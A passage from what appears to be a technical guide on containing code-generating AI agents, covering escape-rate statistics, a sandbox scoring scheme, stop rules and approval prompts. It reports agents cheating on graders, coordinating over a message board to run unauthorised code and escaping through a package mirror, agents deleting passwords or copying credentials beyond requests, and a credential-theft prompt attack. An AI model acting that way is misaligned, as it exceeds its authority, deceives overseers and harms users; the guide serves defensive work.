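|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 950 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 100 |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 10 |
| 30,000 | 0.010% | 1 |

Even one escape may be too many. To keep the chance of any failure in 10,000 runs below 5%, the failure rate per run must be below about 0.0005%, and showing that requires roughly 584,000 clean trials. Removing a connection usually takes less work than running enough trials to show that nobody misuses it.

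The bound also assumes that the engineer notices every failure. If only half of failures appear in the logs, 300 trials with no logged failures are consistent with a failure rate of up to about 2%.

Even a correct bound applies only to the conditions of the trials. A new model may find routes that the old one missed, and a larger token budget gives the same model more attempts. Anthropic reports that attackers on a prompt-injection benchmark succeeded against Claude Opus 4.7 in about 0.1% of single attempts, but in 5–6% of cases after 100 adaptive attempts. Repetition alone could explain the rise, because at least one of 100 independent attempts at 0.1% each would succeed about 9.5% of the time.

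The choice of tasks also matters, because three hundred trials with correctly labelled falls include no case like the mislabelled recording from the Moon. According to OpenAI, most of the July agents, which were mainly discussing unsolved tasks, had already got the correct answer by cheating. They continued because they believed the grader also checked how they had found it, though OpenAI's version did not.

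Runs that can exchange messages are not independent trials either, because a discovery by one agent can change the behaviour of hundreds. In July, one agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, and another then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline.

An engineer should restart the trial count from zero after changing the model, the token budget or the kind of task. The trials should use the largest budget the pipeline allows and include some impossible tasks.

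### Scoring a design from 0 to 4

Trials without a breach do not show which barrier prevented one, or whether the generator ever tested that barrier. *The Agent Sandbox Taxonomy*, an open scoring scheme by georgebuilds, rates the barriers themselves by dividing a sandbox into seven layers and scoring the strength of each from 0 to 4.

| Score | Enforcement | Example for the network |
|---|---|---|
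| 0 | None | Open internet access |
| 1 | The code can bypass it | A setting names a proxy, but programs can connect directly |
| 2 | A separate program enforces it, and the operator can reconfigure that program | A filtering proxy receives all traffic |
| 3 | The kernel enforces it, and nobody can weaken it during the session | The kernel drops traffic to unlisted addresses |
| 4 | The thing at risk does not exist inside the sandbox | The sandbox has no network device |

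Suppose the level 5 simulator runs in a Firecracker microVM that can contact only the package mirror. By the mechanism tables in *Agent Sandbox Taxonomy (AST)*, which contains the full scoring instructions, the design gets these scores:

| Layer | Design | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Compute isolation | MicroVM with its own kernel | 4 |
| Resource limits | Fixed memory and disk, set from outside | 4 |
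| File system | Fresh disk and no shared folders | 4 |
| Network | Kernel filter outside the microVM | 3 |
| Credentials | One temporary credential per run | 4 |
| Control of actions | None | 0 |
| Logging | The harness records every command | 2 |

The scheme treats data theft as addressed if the file system, network and credentials each score at least 2, so this design passes. If the engineer opens the network and puts the harness's key in an environment variable, the network and credential scores fall to 0 while compute isolation stays at 4. georgebuilds calls this combination a false sense of security and the most common setup, but gives no figures on how common it is.

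The scores don't cover every failure. The network score depends on the filter, so it would stay at 3 even if the mirror had its own internet connection, which is how the agents got out in July. No layer covers whether the results are correct either, so all seven scores would stay the same if the simulator used the Moon's gravity.

Scores based only on documentation are preliminary, so the project also supplies a program that tests a sandbox from inside. An engineer can run it after each configuration change, but it can misidentify some virtual machines as unprotected processes. It also cannot detect logs stored outside the sandbox, so a pipeline that keeps its logs there, where they are safest, may get a poor score for logging.

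TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*, an opinion piece by the chief executive of the software company Coder, dates the taxonomy to March 2026 and applies it to OpenAI's July environment. The public statements it used were too vague to score most layers, though the network layer appeared to score a 2. It also points out that no layer covers what happens after containment fails or how quickly an alert reaches a person.

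### What to log and when to stop

Logs have to come from outside the sandbox, but a microVM makes outside observation harder. Companies that tried Claude Cowork found that their security software could not monitor activity inside its virtual machine. Anthropic lets administrators retrieve event logs afterwards, but acknowledges that this is not live monitoring.

The firewall, the mirror and the harness can still record everything that crosses the boundary. The engineer should decide before the run which events will stop it.

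| Event | Who records it | Automatic response |
|---|---|---|
| Request for an unapproved package | Mirror | Refuse and log, because models often invent names |
| Forbidden traffic that has already passed the inner firewall | Outer firewall | Stop the run |
| Port scan or repeated attempts to reach unlisted addresses | Both firewalls | Stop the run |
| Marker in an output or a request | Harness and proxy | Stop every run that shares a service with this one |
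| Changed grader or recording | Hash check outside the sandbox | Stop all runs and discard results since the last good check |
| One run's credential used by another run | Mirror | Revoke it and stop both runs |
| Sandbox crash | Harness | Set the task aside for inspection |
| Missing logs | Log server | Stop the run |

A single refused connection can be harmless, for example when a library looks for updates. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) scores how far an agent exceeded what the user authorised separately from how serious and reversible the consequences are. A harness can use the same distinction to log a small, reversible excess but stop a run for an irreversible one.

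The stop itself takes five steps, all from outside.

1. Block the sandbox's traffic at the outer firewall.
2. Revoke the run's credentials.
3. Pause the microVM and save its memory and disk.
4. Pause other runs that used the same services.
5. Notify a person.

Saving the state preserves evidence that deletion would destroy. OpenAI likewise preserved the mirror's storage when it took the mirror offline on 5 July. Speed matters because a search keeps running while people investigate. OpenAI needed two and a half hours to cancel its run in September, and a search that starts one program per second would start 9,000 more in that time.

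False alarms waste little work when runs are short. If the rules wrongly stop one run in 1,000, a search of 10,000 runs loses ten. Stopping a long training run loses far more, which gives the people responsible for it a reason to let it continue. On 27 June, OpenAI's on-call staff let a training run continue despite an alert about a port scan. A written rule that stops the run automatically takes that decision away from staff.

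### Who may restart a run

The person who approves a restart should not depend on the run's results, and neither the generator nor the harness should be able to restart the run. Before approving it, that person needs to know why the run stopped, check that the repair works, repeat the boundary tests and confirm that no files or credentials from the stopped run remain.

Whoever makes the decision also needs a record of earlier warnings. When OpenAI resumed its tests on 7 July, the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet know about the message board that another team had noticed in May, or understand its importance. With one shared incident log, the person deciding on the restart would have seen that team's report.

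TechRadar's article proposes a similar division of duties for AI companies. Automatic controls would act first, safety officers at each company could shut down a system manually, and an outside body would set standards and audit both.

### Approval prompts

Anthropic's telemetry from Claude Code shows that users approved 93% of requests, the same rate Chen and Lin cite. Most requests may be harmless, so the rate alone does not prove that users were careless. But Anthropic says users paid less attention to each request as the number of requests grew, and NVIDIA warns of the same habit in *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk*.

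Experienced users let Claude Code act without approval about twice as often as new users do, but they also interrupt it more. They seem to watch the overall direction of the work instead of judging each step. This kind of oversight requires someone who is present and understands the commands, and an unattended search has no such person.

Anthropic's operating-system sandbox cut permission prompts by 84%, because commands inside it no longer needed individual approval. If a search of 10,000 programs produced one prompt per program and each took ten seconds to answer, a person would spend about 28 hours answering them. With 84% fewer prompts, it would take 4.4 hours, which is still too long for a person to keep paying careful attention.

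Claude Code's auto mode replaces many permission prompts with a classifier model that judges each command. It blocks about 0.4% of harmless commands but misses about 17% of actions that go beyond the user's request. Anthropic therefore recommends it as an additional layer inside a sandbox.

NVIDIA advises against reusing a user's earlier approvals. If a user allows a legitimate change to a file that runs at every login, a later malicious change to the same file would go through without the user being asked again. Some actions, such as an agent changing its own configuration, should stay forbidden even if a user approves them.

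### Agents that do more than the user asked

A clear statement of what the agent may do can prevent some harmful actions before anyone has to approve them. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents go beyond what they were asked to do when the request is harmless. In one scenario, the agent has to tidy a directory that contains two junk files, two project files and the only copy of some passwords. Three of the four agents tested deleted the passwords.

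The researchers call an action overeager if the request did not explicitly or implicitly authorise it and it changed something or read sensitive data. They used their benchmark of 500 scenarios for about 7,500 runs with four coding agents and six models.

In a separate set of 76 scenarios, the researchers ran each prompt with and without a statement of what the user had consented to. Removing the statement raised the share of overeager runs on Claude Code from 0.0% to 17.1% with GLM-4.6, and from 3.9% to 15.8% with Claude Sonnet 4.6. The 0.0% comes from only 76 runs, so by the 3/n rule the true rate could be almost 4%. When the researchers also varied other features of the scenarios, the effect for GLM-4.6 shrank from 17.1 to 2.6 percentage points.

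The choice of agent made a larger difference. On the 500 scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was overeager in 27.7% of runs in Claude Code but only 1.1% in OpenHands, which tends to ask before continuing. OpenHands also completed slightly more tasks than the other agents. This suggests that asking helps, but the agents differ in other ways, and the experiment did not test how well people answer the agent's questions. The automatic judge was somewhat too strict, since human reviewers who checked a sample of 50 runs rejected about a quarter of its verdicts that a run was overeager.

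*SNARE* (2026), a follow-up with 10,000 runs, found overeager behaviour in 19.51% of harmless tasks. In one, agents asked to move a database copied its live password into a file. SNARE adapts its scenarios to provoke such behaviour, so the figure is not an estimate of how often it happens in everyday use.

A sandbox often permits these actions because they affect files the agent is allowed to change. Rashidi found that none of the access-control papers in a survey of 39 works on execution security addressed this problem. For example, an agent asked to speed up the falling-block simulator might delete old recordings to save space. The prompt should include an instruction to keep the recordings, and the harness should make them read-only.

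### What approval can and cannot catch

Approval works only if the request shows the reviewer what will happen.

| Action | What a reviewer can judge |
|---|---|
| Delete old recordings | What will disappear and whether a copy exists |
| Add a package to the mirror | Its name, version and publisher, but not every line of its code |
| Run a new simulator | Very little, because the command shows only a file name |
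| Upload a file to a listed service | The address, but perhaps not whose account receives the file |
| Exploit a kernel flaw from a running program | Nothing, because the program does not ask |

Approval also fails if an attacker deceives the person who gives it. In an internal test in February 2026, an Anthropic researcher sent an employee a prompt that looked like an ordinary work request. Its set-up steps included an instruction to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. The employee ran it, and Claude sent the credentials in 24 of 25 repetitions. Because the instruction came from the user, comparing Claude's actions with the user's wishes would have shown no conflict. A firewall that blocked the address, or a sandbox without the credentials, would have stopped the theft.

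An engineer should require human approval only for rare decisions that a person can understand, such as adding a package, promoting a simulator or restarting a stopped run. The harness should write the approval request from the actual command and the changed files, because a generator that describes its own action can leave out important details.
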